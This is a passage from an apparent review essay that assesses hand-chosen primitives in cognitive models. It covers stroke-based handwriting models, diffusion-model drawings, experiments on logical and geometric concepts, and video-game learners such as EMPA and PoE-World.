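They scored each model by the improbability it assigned to characters from unfamiliar alphabets, so lower is better. The structured model scored 19.51, the plain network 19.66 and the model in between 20.16. The structured model's lead was statistically reliable but small, and the plain network beat the in-between model, which had explicit strokes. On new characters from familiar alphabets, the plain network did best in two of three comparisons. These scores can't be converted into one-shot error rates, but they suggest that the pen recordings account for part of BPL's advantage over networks that had only images. The structured model's samples also seemed more original. By the researchers' own count, three of its nine sample characters closely resembled a training example, compared with seven of nine for the other two models.

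Their next model could also work from images. *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling* (Feinman and Lake, 2020) dropped BPL's four hand-written relations and let networks learn where strokes tend to go. The model kept the smooth curves, the pen recordings and the ink procedure. On the one-shot test it made 23 mistakes in 400 (5.7%), where BPL made 13. Some of its new drawings had sloppy joins between strokes, which BPL's relations would have prevented. But its invented characters had more of the structure of real ones, because BPL has a hand-made assumption that the strokes of a character are largely independent of each other, which isn't true of real letters. Feinman and Lake left the test with human judges for later work.

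*Drawing out of Distribution with Neuro-Symbolic Generative Models* (Liang, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2022) describes DooD, a model trained on images alone, without the pen recordings. At each step, DooD compares the target with what it has drawn so far, picks a region where ink is missing and fits a curve there. Its renderer is differentiable, meaning that one can calculate how a small shift in a curve would change each pixel. Errors in the pixels can then train the networks that place the curves, without examples of where strokes begin or end. After training only on handwritten digits, DooD could redraw Omniglot characters and even doodles of cars almost perfectly.

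On the one-shot test, DooD was right 73.5% of the time, compared with 94.3% for Feinman and Lake's model and 96.7% for BPL. The gap somewhat overstates the effect of giving up the recordings, since the other two models also used a more elaborate scoring method that compares each pair of images in both directions. Without the recordings, DooD also couldn't learn how much a hand wobbles, as BPL did from people's drawings, so Liang and colleagues looked at its output and chose a sensible noise level themselves.

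They also replaced the curve renderer with a neural network that could turn the same numbers into any patch of ink, which is the nearest thing to removing strokes from the model. The redrawn images became blurry, lost some strokes and were sometimes wrong, with one Omniglot character turning into a 9. The evidence is example images, not one-shot scores or comparisons with people, but it suggests that much of the transfer to new kinds of drawing came from the curves.

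Results from an older model, Attend-Infer-Repeat (AIR), suggest what parts a network learns when they don't have to be strokes. AIR also builds images from parts, but each part is a patch that the network generates freely. When Liang and colleagues sorted both models' parts into groups, DooD's groups were mostly recognizable curves, such as a "c" and its mirror image. Some of AIR's groups contained whole characters, and others mixed parts that looked quite different. AIR was right on only 14.5% of the one-shot trials.

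DooD's strokes look human, but its designers built it to draw with curves. Liang and colleagues tested it on three of the five Omniglot tasks, not including parsing, so they didn't check whether it divides a character where people lift the pen. The finished image doesn't determine those divisions. For example, a plus sign drawn as two crossing lines can have the same pixels as one drawn as four short lines that meet in the middle.

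Recent work on Chinese characters gives models similar vocabularies. *Bridging Vision, Language, and Mathematics* (2025) trained a model to rebuild characters from Bézier curves, the kind DooD uses. The model scored 0.568 on oracle bone script, an ancient form of Chinese writing absent from its training, 15.9% better than GPT-4o. The paper takes this as support for the idea that the model learned a transferable geometric grammar. That may be right, but GPT-4o had no comparable training on the task, so the result doesn't show what the curves contributed. *Persistent Memory and Iterative Improvement in an LLM Agent for Chinese-Character Drawing* (2026) has a language model draw characters under five conditions. In two of them, the model is given the number of strokes, where each one starts and ends, and how they join. The paper calls this privileged information, and BPL extracted most of it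 from the pen recordings.

### Drawing without strokes

Diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, are not given strokes. They learn to remove noise from images, and generate new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. In *Diffusion Models as Artists*, Boutin, Fel and colleagues (2023) gave such models one drawing of an unfamiliar thing and used them to generate variations of it.

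They mostly used doodles instead of Omniglot, because the people who drew Omniglot's characters were told to copy an example as accurately as they could. This criticism is fair, and it also applies to BPL, which learned about variation from those copies. The copies probably differ less than people's letters would if they were free to vary them. The new doodle dataset had 665 kinds of drawing, with 500 variations of each, and each variation was drawn in under 20 seconds.

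Boutin and colleagues used one neural network to measure recognizability, meaning how often a classifier assigned a drawing to the right category, and another to measure how varied the drawings were. On average, diffusion models came closer to people than two older kinds of image generator did. But when the researchers sorted the drawings by originality, meaning their distance from the example, they found that people could move further from the example while keeping their drawings recognizable. At an originality of 0.75, people's drawings were still 96% recognizable, compared with 92% and 87% for two diffusion models.

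To find out why, the researchers had 102 people mark the parts of a drawing that mattered for recognizing it, and computed maps of the important parts for a diffusion model. People relied on fewer and smaller features than the model did. For a cat's head, they marked the ears, while the model gave weight to the whole outline. Someone who knows that the ears matter can draw the rest almost any way they like, which may explain how people's drawings can be original and still recognizable.

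A year later, *Latent Representation Matters* (Boutin, Mukherji and colleagues, 2024) reported that the gap was "almost closed". Its models compress each drawing into a short code and then run the diffusion on the codes. The researchers tried six ways of shaping the code, and the best pulled drawings of the same thing towards a typical example. That version's drawings almost matched people's in average originality and recognizability, and its maps of important features agreed with human maps better than those of any other version compared.

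"Almost closed" is too strong a conclusion from this. The main comparison uses averages, and the diffusion models were already close to people on average in 2023. The difference appeared when the drawings were sorted by originality. Boutin and colleagues also tried many settings for each method and picked the one that came nearest to the human result, so part of the match comes from selection. BPL's 52% came from human judges, whereas Boutin and colleagues used networks, which they acknowledge may not process drawings as people do.

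Still, these results count against the idea that a model must have strokes to draw in a human-like way. Without strokes, the models needed a lot of data, about 275,000 training drawings compared with 19,280 for BPL, though the two sets contain drawings of different things. People made all 275,000 drawings and sorted them into categories, so human concepts still reached the models through the data. The best model represents each drawing as a list of 128 numbers. A map can show that a cat's ears influenced the result, but nothing in the method makes any one of those numbers stand for an ear.

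## Logical rules and geometric shapes: testing primitives against human judgments

The best defence of choosing primitives by hand is that each choice is a hypothesis about how people think, which the 128 numbers inside a diffusion model are not. If a language has a term for "or" but none for "one or the other but not both", this implies that people will find the second harder to learn. If an experiment shows that they don't, the modeler has to change the language.

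Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, tested logical vocabularies this way. They turn Goodman's grue problem into a method. People learn simple concepts faster, so the concepts they learn fast are a clue to the vocabulary they think in. The number of connectives in the shortest expression of a concept shows how the clue works:

| | and, or, not | The same, plus "if and only if" | NAND alone |
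|---|---|---|---|
| Not blue | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circle or blue | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Circle or blue, but not both | 4 | 2 | 5 |

(NAND means "not both". One can build every other connective from it, which is why it appeals to anyone who expects the mind's basic vocabulary to be minimal.)

All three languages can express the same concepts, but they differ in which concepts should be easy. With "and", "or" and "not", the last concept should be much harder than the one above it, while with NAND alone, both should be fairly hard.

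### What does "wudsy" mean?

In the experiment, people had to work out the meaning of *wudsy*, a word in an alien language. Each person saw 25 groups of one to five shapes, about 75 shapes in all. The shapes were circles, squares or triangles in three colours and three sizes, and whether a shape was wudsy could depend on the others in its group. For each group, people marked the shapes they thought were wudsy and then saw the right answers, which stayed on the screen. After a mistake they had to wait five seconds.

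The researchers wrote 108 concepts, from "blue" to "the same shape as exactly one other blue object", and recruited 1,596 people online. Each concept had two fixed sequences of groups of objects, and about 20 people saw each sequence. Average accuracy was 78%, compared with 56% for guessing. "Circle or blue" was in the easiest third of the concepts, and "circle or blue, but not both" was in the middle third. People often seemed to grasp a concept all at once and then made almost no mistakes. The hardest third may include some concepts that nobody learned.

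To compare languages, Piantadosi and colleagues built a Bayesian learner that could run with any of them. It assigns each primitive a prior probability and favors short expressions. It also answers at random some of the time and gives older examples less weight, so that one ten places back counts about a tenth as much as a recent one. The researchers fitted these settings to the answers of the people who had seen one sequence for each concept, then measured how probable the fitted model made the answers of the people who had seen the other sequence. Extra settings give a language little advantage on this test, because settings that fit quirks of the first group tend to fit the second group badly.

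### Which languages the data rejected

These are the results for the concepts that need only logical connectives:

| Language or model | Score behind the best | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| and, or, not, "implies", "if and only if" | 0 | 0.88 |
| and, or, not, "if and only if" | 8 | 0.88 |
| Every concept is an "and" of "or"s | 36 | 0.89 |
| Every concept is an "or" of "and"s | 47 | 0.89 |
| and, or, not | 130 | 0.87 |
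| Horn clauses ("if A and B, then C") | 185 | 0.87 |
| NAND alone | 519 | 0.84 |
| The best language, with no preference for short expressions | 2,825 | 0.77 |
| Similarity to earlier examples, no rules | 7,338 | 0.55 |
| Single features only, no connectives | 15,374 | 0.54 |

(The score is the log-probability of the second group's answers. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in those answers that the model explains.)

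The data clearly count against NAND and against Horn clauses, a format popular in AI because it makes inference efficient. They don't show which language is best. When the researchers repeated the analysis, which takes about 50 days of processor time per run, the top four languages changed places. The researchers conclude that people have a richer set of connectives than "and", "or" and "not". The evidence for that is weaker than the ranking suggests, because their conservative significance test found no reliable difference between the language with only those three connectives and the best one.

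The right-hand column shows that a good fit is weak evidence for a particular vocabulary. Nobody believes in NAND as a vocabulary, and this experiment rejects it, yet a model using it explained 84% of the variation in people's answers, only four points less than the best language. Removing the preference for short expressions lowered the fit by 11 points, and removing connectives altogether lowered it by 34. So most of the behavioural match came from combining features into rules and preferring short rules, and little came from the particular connectives. The fitted probabilities probably helped NAND, because they let a poor language partly adapt to the data. Every version received colour, shape and size as ready-made features.

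The researchers then added quantifiers, such as "some" and "every", and tested the languages on all 108 concepts. The best language had "some", "every" and "at most one", and explained 66% of the variation. Its lead over the runner-up, which also had exact small numbers, was statistically significant, though Piantadosi and colleagues caution that the ranking of the top languages depends somewhat on how they split the data. The clearest result was that terms that quantify over properties, as in "there is a colour that all of these share", made the fit worse whichever other terms the language had.

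Languages with no quantifiers still explained 58% or 59%, although they can't express most of the harder concepts. People mostly failed to learn those concepts too and settled on something simpler. For example, if wudsy means "blue, and the same shape as another object", then "blue" alone is right most of the time, and a language without quantifiers can express "blue".

This method can also measure how much an operation adds to a rule's complexity. Variable binding lets a rule refer to the same thing twice, as in "two parts of the same shape, whatever that shape is". *Learning abstract visual concepts via probabilistic program induction* reports results suggesting that people bind variables automatically, so that binding adds nothing to the complexity of a rule. A modeler who had counted each binding as a few extra bits would have had to revise the language.

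Piantadosi and colleagues note that their experiment measures only what adults find natural to learn from a few dozen examples. People can still understand NAND when somebody explains it. The winning primitives also need not be innate. An adult may have built "if and only if" from simpler parts in childhood and stored the result, and it would still appear as a primitive in the experiment.

### A programming language as a theory of other minds

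Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, make the bolder proposal that a person's theory of mind, meaning whatever people use to reason about what others believe and want, is itself a DSL. Their example is memo, a programming language with terms such as "thinks", "knows", "wants" and "chooses", which several laboratories use to model social reasoning. Each model covers one situation, but the language can generate models for any number of people, including people who think about what other people think. Chandra and colleagues therefore argue that the language is a better candidate for the theory than any single model.

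Chandra and colleagues say the theory's content lies in the programs that memo rejects. Suppose Ali is equally likely to go to either of two bars, and Zoe wants to find him but doesn't know which he chose. If meeting him is worth 10 points to her, each bar is worth 5 on average, so she may as well toss a coin, and she'll find him half the time. In a general-purpose probabilistic language such as WebPPL, a programmer can easily give a weight of $e^{10}$ to every outcome in which they meet and a weight of 1 to the others. That program runs and gives a 99.995% chance that they meet, as if Zoe could read Ali's mind. Chandra and colleagues say that even experienced programmers often make this kind of mistake. In memo, the equivalent program produces an error because Zoe's choice depends on a fact she doesn't know.

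This makes "people can't know what they haven't found out" a rule of the language, and one could test whether human reasoning obeys it. But ordinary predictions can't show that people think in something like memo because, as Chandra and colleagues point out, memo programs translate almost one for one into WebPPL. Correct programs for Zoe's evening give the same numbers in both languages, so people's guesses about where she will go can't be evidence for one over the other. The evidence would have to come from mistakes that people never make, or from people who reason differently. For the second kind, Chandra and colleagues suggest writing another language to model a three-year-old who can't yet represent false beliefs, and comparing it with memo. That would test the two vocabularies against each other, although "thinks" and "wants" are primitives in memo because English-speaking adults already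 explain each other in those terms.

### Who chose the concepts?

A comparison between vocabularies is only fair if the experiment includes concepts that any of them could fail to explain. Johnson, Vong and colleagues (2021) note in *Fast and flexible* that in many experiments of this type, the grammar being tested also generates the concepts that people have to learn. As a result, the experiments only cover concepts that the grammar can express easily.

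Drawing the test concepts from the psychologist's own language favours the model, first because the model can then express every concept it is tested on. If the language has no term for "most", nobody in the experiment has to learn "the colour that most of them have". People may find that concept trivially easy, but the model isn't penalised for lacking it. Rival languages are also at a disadvantage, because they are tested on concepts that are short in the psychologist's language. Finally, the model can partly predict difficulty even if its primitives are wrong, because a grammar builds complicated concepts by combining simple ones. A rule with five stacked conditions is long in nearly any vocabulary and hard for nearly anyone, so length and difficulty will be correlated whichever primitives are used. NAND's 84% may partly reflect this.

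The objection doesn't fully apply to Piantadosi and colleagues, because they wrote their 108 concepts by hand instead of generating them. But they chose concepts they expected to reveal the logical operations they cared about, and they acknowledge that the list may not be representative of human concepts. They also say that the languages with exact small numbers might have done better if more of the concepts had required counting. So the choice of concepts may have influenced which language did best.

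Johnson and colleagues preferred ARC, a set of visual puzzles that one person designed without a fixed grammar. When they asked people to describe their solutions, the answers included "tetris" and "vessel", and a couple of people called a coloured square to the left of some boxes a "tail". Someone listing primitives for coloured grids probably wouldn't include "tail".

Ellis also demonstrated this directly by adding two concepts to the wudsy experiment: shapes with the most common colour, and shapes with the least common colour. The 16 participants, mostly from his own department, learned both quickly. A model with 28 logical primitives that the experiment's creator had selected had fitted people well on the original concepts. It couldn't learn either new concept from any number of examples, because its language can't express them.

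### English sentences instead of a logic

Ellis's model, discussed earlier for the number game, predicted that people would learn both colour concepts, needing two groups of shapes for the most common colour and four for the least common. People learned the least common colour after three. Ellis's model uses rules that a language model proposes in English, without a list of primitives. A second step translates each rule into Python so that a computer can check it against the examples.

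Ellis's model, with 100 proposed rules for each group of shapes, explained 81% of the variation in people's answers in the original wudsy data. GPT-4 on its own did much worse. The 28-primitive model did somewhat worse than Ellis's, even with about a billion steps of search. Ellis used only the first 15 groups in each sequence, so his 81% isn't comparable with the 66% in the 2016 study.

Comparing the two priors Ellis tried helps show how much of this match comes from English and how much from fitting the model to people. The first prior is the probability that a language model gives to the sentence as text. The second turns each sentence into 384 numbers and learns a weight for each number from human judgments, so a rule becomes more probable if similar rules helped to predict what people said. In the number game, the first prior already gave a decent fit. For the logical concepts, the fitting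 was critical, because one rule can have many wordings and the unfitted prior depended more on the wording than on the rule.

This model replaces a hand-written grammar with about 400 settings learned from people. The test of those settings on numbers was fairly easy. The human data cover only eight sets of examples, and although Ellis always held out the judgment he was predicting, the model could have learned from the same people's ratings of other numbers after the same examples. The wudsy test was harder because it used different people and different sequences, and the colour concepts were harder still because Ellis had estimated the prior before anyone had seen them. When he tuned the prior for correct answers instead of human ones, the model became slightly more accurate than people but fitted their answers less well.

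DreamCoder's worse fit to the number judgments is weaker evidence about vocabulary than it seems, because DreamCoder already had the relevant concepts. Its starting language included squares, intervals, multiples and powers as primitives, so "powers of two" needed only the function for powers and the number 2. Ellis checked that DreamCoder had found good programs for all eight sets of examples. He attributes the gap to the difference in representation and to how each system set its probabilities. DreamCoder set them to best explain the example numbers, while Ellis fitted his directly to the ratings he wanted to predict. That second difference could account for much of the gap. Ellis's own Python version is a fairer comparison because it also had a fitted prior, and his English version still matched the judgments better.

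None of this shows that people think in English. In the wudsy experiment, participants also had to write down what they thought the word meant. Some were learning "the single tallest shape" and others "one of the tallest", where ties count. People in both groups wrote "tallest", which Piantadosi and colleagues take as some evidence that they weren't storing the concept as an English phrase. Ellis treats English only as a stand-in for whatever the inner language is, and his model also needs Python to settle what a phrase like "tallest" means. The model's success suggests that the 28 primitives were too few, but it doesn't supply a better list.

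### People, baboons and quadrilaterals

The wudsy experiment tested only human adults and compared them only with rule-based models and simple baselines. Research on shape perception also tests other animals and neural networks. Sablé-Meyer, Fagot and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitivity to geometric shape regularity in humans and baboons*, used a task that needs no instructions. Participants see six quadrilaterals, five of them the same shape, and have to pick the intruder, which is that shape with one corner moved, always by the same amount. The task used 11 kinds of quadrilateral, including squares, according to *Humans Share an Exceptional Sense of Geometry*, an account by CEA, one of the institutes involved.

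People found the intruder much more easily among squares and other regular shapes than among irregular ones. If they had judged the shapes by how much of the outline had changed, all 11 kinds should have been about equally hard. Adults without formal education also found the regular shapes easier, so geometry lessons can't be the whole explanation.

The baboons could do the task with ordinary pictures, such as an apple among five slices of watermelon, but The New York Times reported that their performance collapsed when the pictures were regular polygons. They showed no advantage for regular shapes even after extensive training. The newspaper also quoted the primatologist Frans de Waal, who found the results striking but said that researchers would need to test apes before making any claim about human uniqueness.

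*Sensitivity to geometric shape* (Bownds, 2021) reproduces the abstract, which also reports how several models performed. Convolutional neural networks behaved like the baboons, and neither they nor another type of network behaved like people. A symbolic model using exact properties from Euclidean geometry, such as right angles and parallel sides, fitted the human results closely. The researchers describe the effect as "a putative signature of human singularity" and as a challenge to models without symbols.

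The circularity objection applies here too, because the symbolic model uses the same properties that distinguish a square from a rectangle or a parallelogram, and the researchers built that regularity into the stimuli. But baboons saw the same kinds of stimuli and showed no effect of regularity, so the effect must also depend on the viewer. The wudsy study had no such control.

### A language for drawing shapes

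In *A Language of Thought for the Mental Representation of Geometric Shapes* (2022), Sablé-Meyer, Ellis, Tenenbaum and Dehaene proposed a language in which short programs move a pen. A program can draw, turn, repeat a step, join two pieces or put one shape inside another. The program for a square repeats "draw a line, turn 90 degrees" four times. An irregular quadrilateral needs a separate length and angle for each side, so its program is longer. They also proposed that people perceive a shape by finding the shortest program that draws it, and should therefore find shapes with longer programs harder to remember. Their experiments supported this.

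The language belongs to a family that Dehaene's group has used for several kinds of material. In lecture slides, Dehaene (2024) summarizes the version for sequences of positions as a small set of numerical and geometrical primitives combined by repetition, possibly with variations. One of his examples is a zigzag, whose eight positions a person can memorize as a single idea. If the corners of an octagon are numbered 0 to 7, a program can start at 0, jump to its mirror image at 7, then do the same from 1, 2 and 3, which gives 0, 7, 1, 6, 2, 5, 3, 4.

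Dehaene also reports that this language, unchanged, predicts how complex people find sequences of two sounds. This is a good reply to the circularity objection, because the researchers had fixed the primitives before they collected the new data. But it tests only part of the language, because with two sounds every geometrical operation either stays on the same sound or switches to the other. The result therefore mostly supports repetition and provides little evidence about mirror images and rotations.

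### Networks without the language

The argument for geometric primitives relied heavily on the failure of neural networks, but later studies found networks that behaved more like people. In *Relational Constraints on Neural Networks Reproduce Human Biases towards Abstract Geometric Regularity* (2023), Campbell and colleagues gave a network no symbols or list of Euclidean properties. They restricted its architecture to encourage it to process relations between its inputs, and trained it on a suitable series of tasks. The network then showed a human-like advantage for regular shapes in two geometry tasks. A year later, in *Human-Like Geometric Abstraction in Large Pre-trained Neural Networks*, they tested large general-purpose networks that others had trained. These also processed geometric shapes in a more human-like way than the networks in the earlier studies.

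The first network had some hand-made structure. "Parallel" and "equal in length" are relations, so a designer who steers a network towards relations gives it some of what the symbolic model had, in a much more general form. The large networks were not steered this way, but they learned from enormous collections of images that people had made or selected. Buildings, screens and printed pages are full of right angles, and exposure to many of them might be enough to make any system treat squares as special. This explains the human results less well, because adults without schooling also show the effect, though most of them have presumably seen plenty of man-made objects.

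Brain data give similar results. In *A geometric shape regularity effect in the human brain*, Sablé-Meyer, Benjamin and colleagues, who favor the symbolic view, found that convolutional networks could account for the early visual response to shapes but not for later activity elsewhere in the brain. Both a model based on discrete geometric properties and a transformer, a more advanced type of vision network, could account for the later activity.

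The 2021 argument was that only a symbolic model behaves like people, so people probably use symbols. Campbell and colleagues removed the premise, but they didn't show that the conclusion is false. A network that finds squares easy may have learned something that functions like "right angle" and "parallel". In that case, the hand-written language also describes the network at a higher level, and its primitives were a correct hypothesis, even though a modeler doesn't need to build them in. Chandra and colleagues allow for this when they say that one can ask which cognitive representations a neural network implements. Alternatively, the network may use a mixture of cues that has no short description and happens to rank the shapes in the same order. With only 11 kinds of quadrilateral, running roughly from regular to irregular, many mechanisms could produce a similar ranking.

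Shapes for which the two explanations predict different results would provide better evidence. If people use exact properties, a square should lose most of its advantage as soon as its angles are visibly off, say at 85 degrees, and a further change to 80 should matter much less. If they judge how close a shape is to squares they have seen, the advantage should fade gradually. Researchers could run the same shapes through the networks, then check whether any network that matches people has a component that responds to parallel sides in shapes that were not in its training data.

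## Video games: learners given objects and collision rules

A model has an advantage when researchers test it on concepts from its own language, and video game researchers have sometimes used the same language for both the tests and the model. EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent) learns simple games about as quickly as people do. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) gave it the kind of knowledge they think people bring to a new game, for instance that the world consists of objects and that things happen when objects touch.

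EMPA's theory of a game is a program in a subset of the Video Game Description Language (VGDL). The program specifies how each class of object moves, what happens when objects of two classes collide, and how the game ends. An object can stay put, fly in a straight line, wander at random, or chase or avoid another class. EMPA considers 14 collision effects, such as blocking, picking up, destroying, cloning and teleporting. In every ending it considers, some class has no objects left.

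### Learning Zelda, step by step

In the researchers' version of Zelda, the player has to pick up a key and take it to a door while avoiding spiders and other dangerous creatures. People saw only blocks of plain colour, so nothing on the screen looked like a key or a spider. EMPA didn't have to interpret a screen, because it received a list of objects at every step:

| | Given to EMPA | Worked out by EMPA |
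|---|---|---|
| Objects | Where each one is and which class it belongs to | How each class moves |
| Special roles | Which object it controls, and which are walls | What walls do |
| Collisions | Which objects touched, and what kind of event followed | The rule behind the event, and whether it depends on what the player carries |
| Ending | Whether the level ended in a win or a loss | Which class had to run out |

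EMPA spends the first 15 steps of a new game watching without moving. Suppose a creature moves one square to the right three times in a row. If it flies in a straight line at that speed, each move had probability 1. If it wanders at random, it was equally likely to stay put or go in any of four directions, so each move had probability 1/5. The three moves therefore favour the straight line by 125 to 1.

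EMPA then aims to touch one object of every class it hasn't yet touched. It searches for a route by simulating moves under its most probable theory. Each search is initially limited to 1,000 simulated states. EMPA drops states that contain nothing new and prefers those in which the relevant objects are closer together. After several dozen steps in Zelda, it has learned that walls block it and spiders kill it, and from then on it plans routes that avoid the spiders.

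A few hundred steps into the game, EMPA has picked up the key. VGDL allows the result of a collision to depend on what the player is carrying, so the key might now let it walk through walls or survive a spider. EMPA therefore goes back to testing every class. About a hundred steps later, it has found only one difference, which is that touching the door now wins the level. In simplified notation, its theory is roughly this:

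```
spider            moves at random
player + wall     player steps back
player + spider   player disappears
player + key      player picks up key
player + door     door disappears, if the player has a key
win               no doors left
lose              no players left
```

On the next level, EMPA can plan a winning route immediately, even though the layout is different. If that level contains a new creature, such as a bat, it may also go and touch the creature.

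EMPA can learn this quickly because VGDL rules out so much. Ten classes of object allow over $3.6 \times 10^{37}$ possible games, so identifying one takes about 125 bits. But EMPA assumes that a collision between two given classes always has the same effect, and ten classes make only 45 pairs, so a single collision can reveal most of what there is to learn about a pair. EMPA also gives every VGDL description the same prior probability, so it doesn't favor short programs. VGDL therefore affects the prior only through what it leaves out, whereas the language in the number game affected it through the length of each program.

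### Ninety games and 300 people

Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. Each person played six games, so each game had 20 players. The researchers took 17 games from an existing AI competition, designed 10 themselves, and made the rest by changing the rules of those 27. They measured learning efficiency by multiplying the share of a game's levels that a player completed by the number of levels completed per step.

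EMPA was more efficient than people on about two-thirds of the 90 games and within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79. A factor of ten in either direction is a loose standard for a match, but DDQN, a deep reinforcement-learning system, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. People and EMPA could finish Zelda within 500 steps, while DDQN needed 100,000 steps to win four levels and had not completed the fifth after a million.

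Like people, EMPA also took short, direct paths to particular objects and touched deadly objects only a handful of times, while DDQN typically touched them hundreds or thousands of times. But people seem to know that a game usually has only one way to win. EMPA lacks that knowledge, so it sometimes kept searching for other ways to win after it had won.

The comparison with DDQN can't isolate the effect of VGDL, because DDQN also lacked EMPA's object list, planner and exploration goals. It learned from images and explored at random. Tsividis and colleagues don't present DDQN as a serious rival account of how people learn.

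In lesion experiments, EMPA failed dramatically on games that require a long sequence of steps before the first win when random moves replaced its exploration. Removing parts of its planner often left it unable to win even one level. The lesioned versions still had VGDL and the object list, but their failure rates were comparable to DDQN's, so objects and collision rules weren't enough for human-like speed. However, EMPA's exploration and planning also use VGDL's terms, since its goals have forms like "touch a door" or "get the number of diamonds down to zero". No lesion removed VGDL or replaced it with another language.

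All of the games were VGDL programs, which is close to the circularity that Johnson and colleagues found in concept-learning experiments. The games and EMPA's language overlap almost completely. The exception is that a player can win some games by surviving for 500 steps, a condition EMPA can't express but can still meet by staying alive. None of the games had a rule like a door opening while the player is in the same row as a lamp. People would probably work out that rule after a few tries, but EMPA never could, because its language allows this kind of change only when objects touch. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the approach would work as well in environments that match its hypotheses less closely.

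### Hiding the objects from people

EMPA's starting knowledge would be easier to defend if people also depended on such knowledge. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people do. They designed a platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then made versions with a different appearance or different controls but the same layout and shortest solution. A different group of 120 people played each version.

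| Version | Minutes | Deaths | Distinct positions visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual key sequence | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects are plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Background looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Misleading pictures (spikes look like ice cream) | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Same background, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
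| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All of these visual cues hidden | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of 120 did. Of the single changes, hiding which things were objects and making similar things look different had the largest effects. So knowing what a key is for helped players, but less than being able to tell where the objects were and assume that things that look alike behave alike. When all the cues were missing, so many people gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25, and many who finished did so by memorizing the game. The 20 minutes may therefore understate the difficulty.

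Dubey and colleagues tested whether the altered games were simply harder to see by running a deep reinforcement-learning agent on similar versions of a smaller game. Plain blocks, decoys and confusing backgrounds made no significant difference to the agent, which is good evidence that people slowed down because they could no longer use their knowledge. Removing visual similarity, however, nearly doubled the number of steps the agent needed. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, whose design assumes that similar patches of an image mean similar things, so the agent also had some knowledge built in.

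These results justify building objects and similarity into a model of how an adult plays a new game. A model without them would describe someone playing the last version in the table. The results also make it look sensible for EMPA to touch one object of each class and assume that the rest of the class behaves the same way. But they don't show that an engineer has to write this knowledge by hand. People learn about keys and ladders from experience, and Dubey and colleagues suggest that machines could either be given such knowledge or acquire it from earlier tasks. The results also don't support VGDL's particular list of 14 effects.

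The knowledge can also lower people's scores. In another game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal, and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent moving at random found rewards hidden in the empty space and collected almost four times as much as the people did.

A fairer comparison would degrade EMPA's input the way Dubey and colleagues degraded people's. If EMPA received each decoy block as an object of a new class, it would have to touch them all, and it would probably slow down too.

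### Rules written as ordinary code

Later systems replaced the game language with Python and had a language model write the programs. Python is universal, so it can express the door that responds to a lamp. *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) describes an agent that writes a program to explain what it has seen so far. The program must also make optimistic predictions about the reward the agent can achieve, which gives the agent something to try. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the language model writes the format for describing a state as well as the rules. Once the program exists, planning only requires running it.

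WorldCoder needed less experience than deep reinforcement learning, and could adapt to a new environment by editing its code. But Tang and colleagues tested it on gridworlds and task planning, where people have already divided the world into cells or objects with names, and in that sense supplied WorldCoder's objects.

Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, extended the idea to two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Instead of one large program, PoE-World has a language model write hundreds of small ones, each covering a single regularity, such as "a player who touches a skull dies". It gives each program a weight and multiplies their predictions:

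$$P(\text{next state}) \propto \prod_i P_i(\text{next state})^{\theta_i}$$

Suppose one program, with weight 1, gives a 90% chance that the player moves left and a 10% chance that the player stands still, while another, with weight 2, gives the reverse. The product for moving left is $0.9 \times 0.1^2 = 0.009$, and for standing still it is $0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.081$, so PoE-World gives a 90% chance that the player stands still. A program about deaths doesn't affect this result because it treats all movements as equally likely. PoE-World learns the weights from the recorded play and deletes programs whose weight is too low.

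PoE-World started from under 1,000 frames of demonstration and then played at most 3,000 steps. It scored −12.3 at Pong, where −21 is the worst possible result, compared with −17 for WorldCoder. A standard deep-learning method scored −21 after 100,000 steps and 17 after 20 million. In Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World was the only method to pick up the key, and it did so again on a rearranged map without a new demonstration. On frames from random play, it predicted the whole next state correctly 31% of the time, compared with 10% for WorldCoder. Any one rule in its model of the game is easy to read, but the whole model is not, because it runs to over 4,000 lines.

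PoE-World gets its objects from OCAtari, a hand-made routine that turns each frame into a list of objects with their categories, positions and speeds. The routine wasn't reliable enough, so Piriyakulkij and colleagues repaired it by hand for each game, which they say made it infeasible to run their method on the full set of Atari games. They also say that earlier systems with restricted languages, such as EMPA, did well on benchmarks designed together with those languages. Their own system no longer restricts the language for rules, but it still depends on people for its object list.

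The list also supplies human concepts through its labels. From words like "skull" and "ladder", a language model can infer a good deal about the objects before anything moves, and its training data may include text about the game. Replacing the labels with arbitrary codes would show how much they help, much as the EMPA experiment used coloured blocks in place of familiar pictures.

A successor from 2026 provides some evidence on what happens when there is less help. Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind-Studio*, also use OCAtari's objects, but add what they call a skill file, which describes the types of object, the actions and the fixed layout of the game. Their system writes one complete program. In Montezuma's Revenge, they measured how often the program put the player on exactly the right pixel one step later:

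| Language model writing the program | With the skill file | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 46% | 24% |
| Qwen3-Max | 35% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31% | 30% |

Two of the three models lost about half of their accuracy or more, even though they still had the object list. No version omitted the list.

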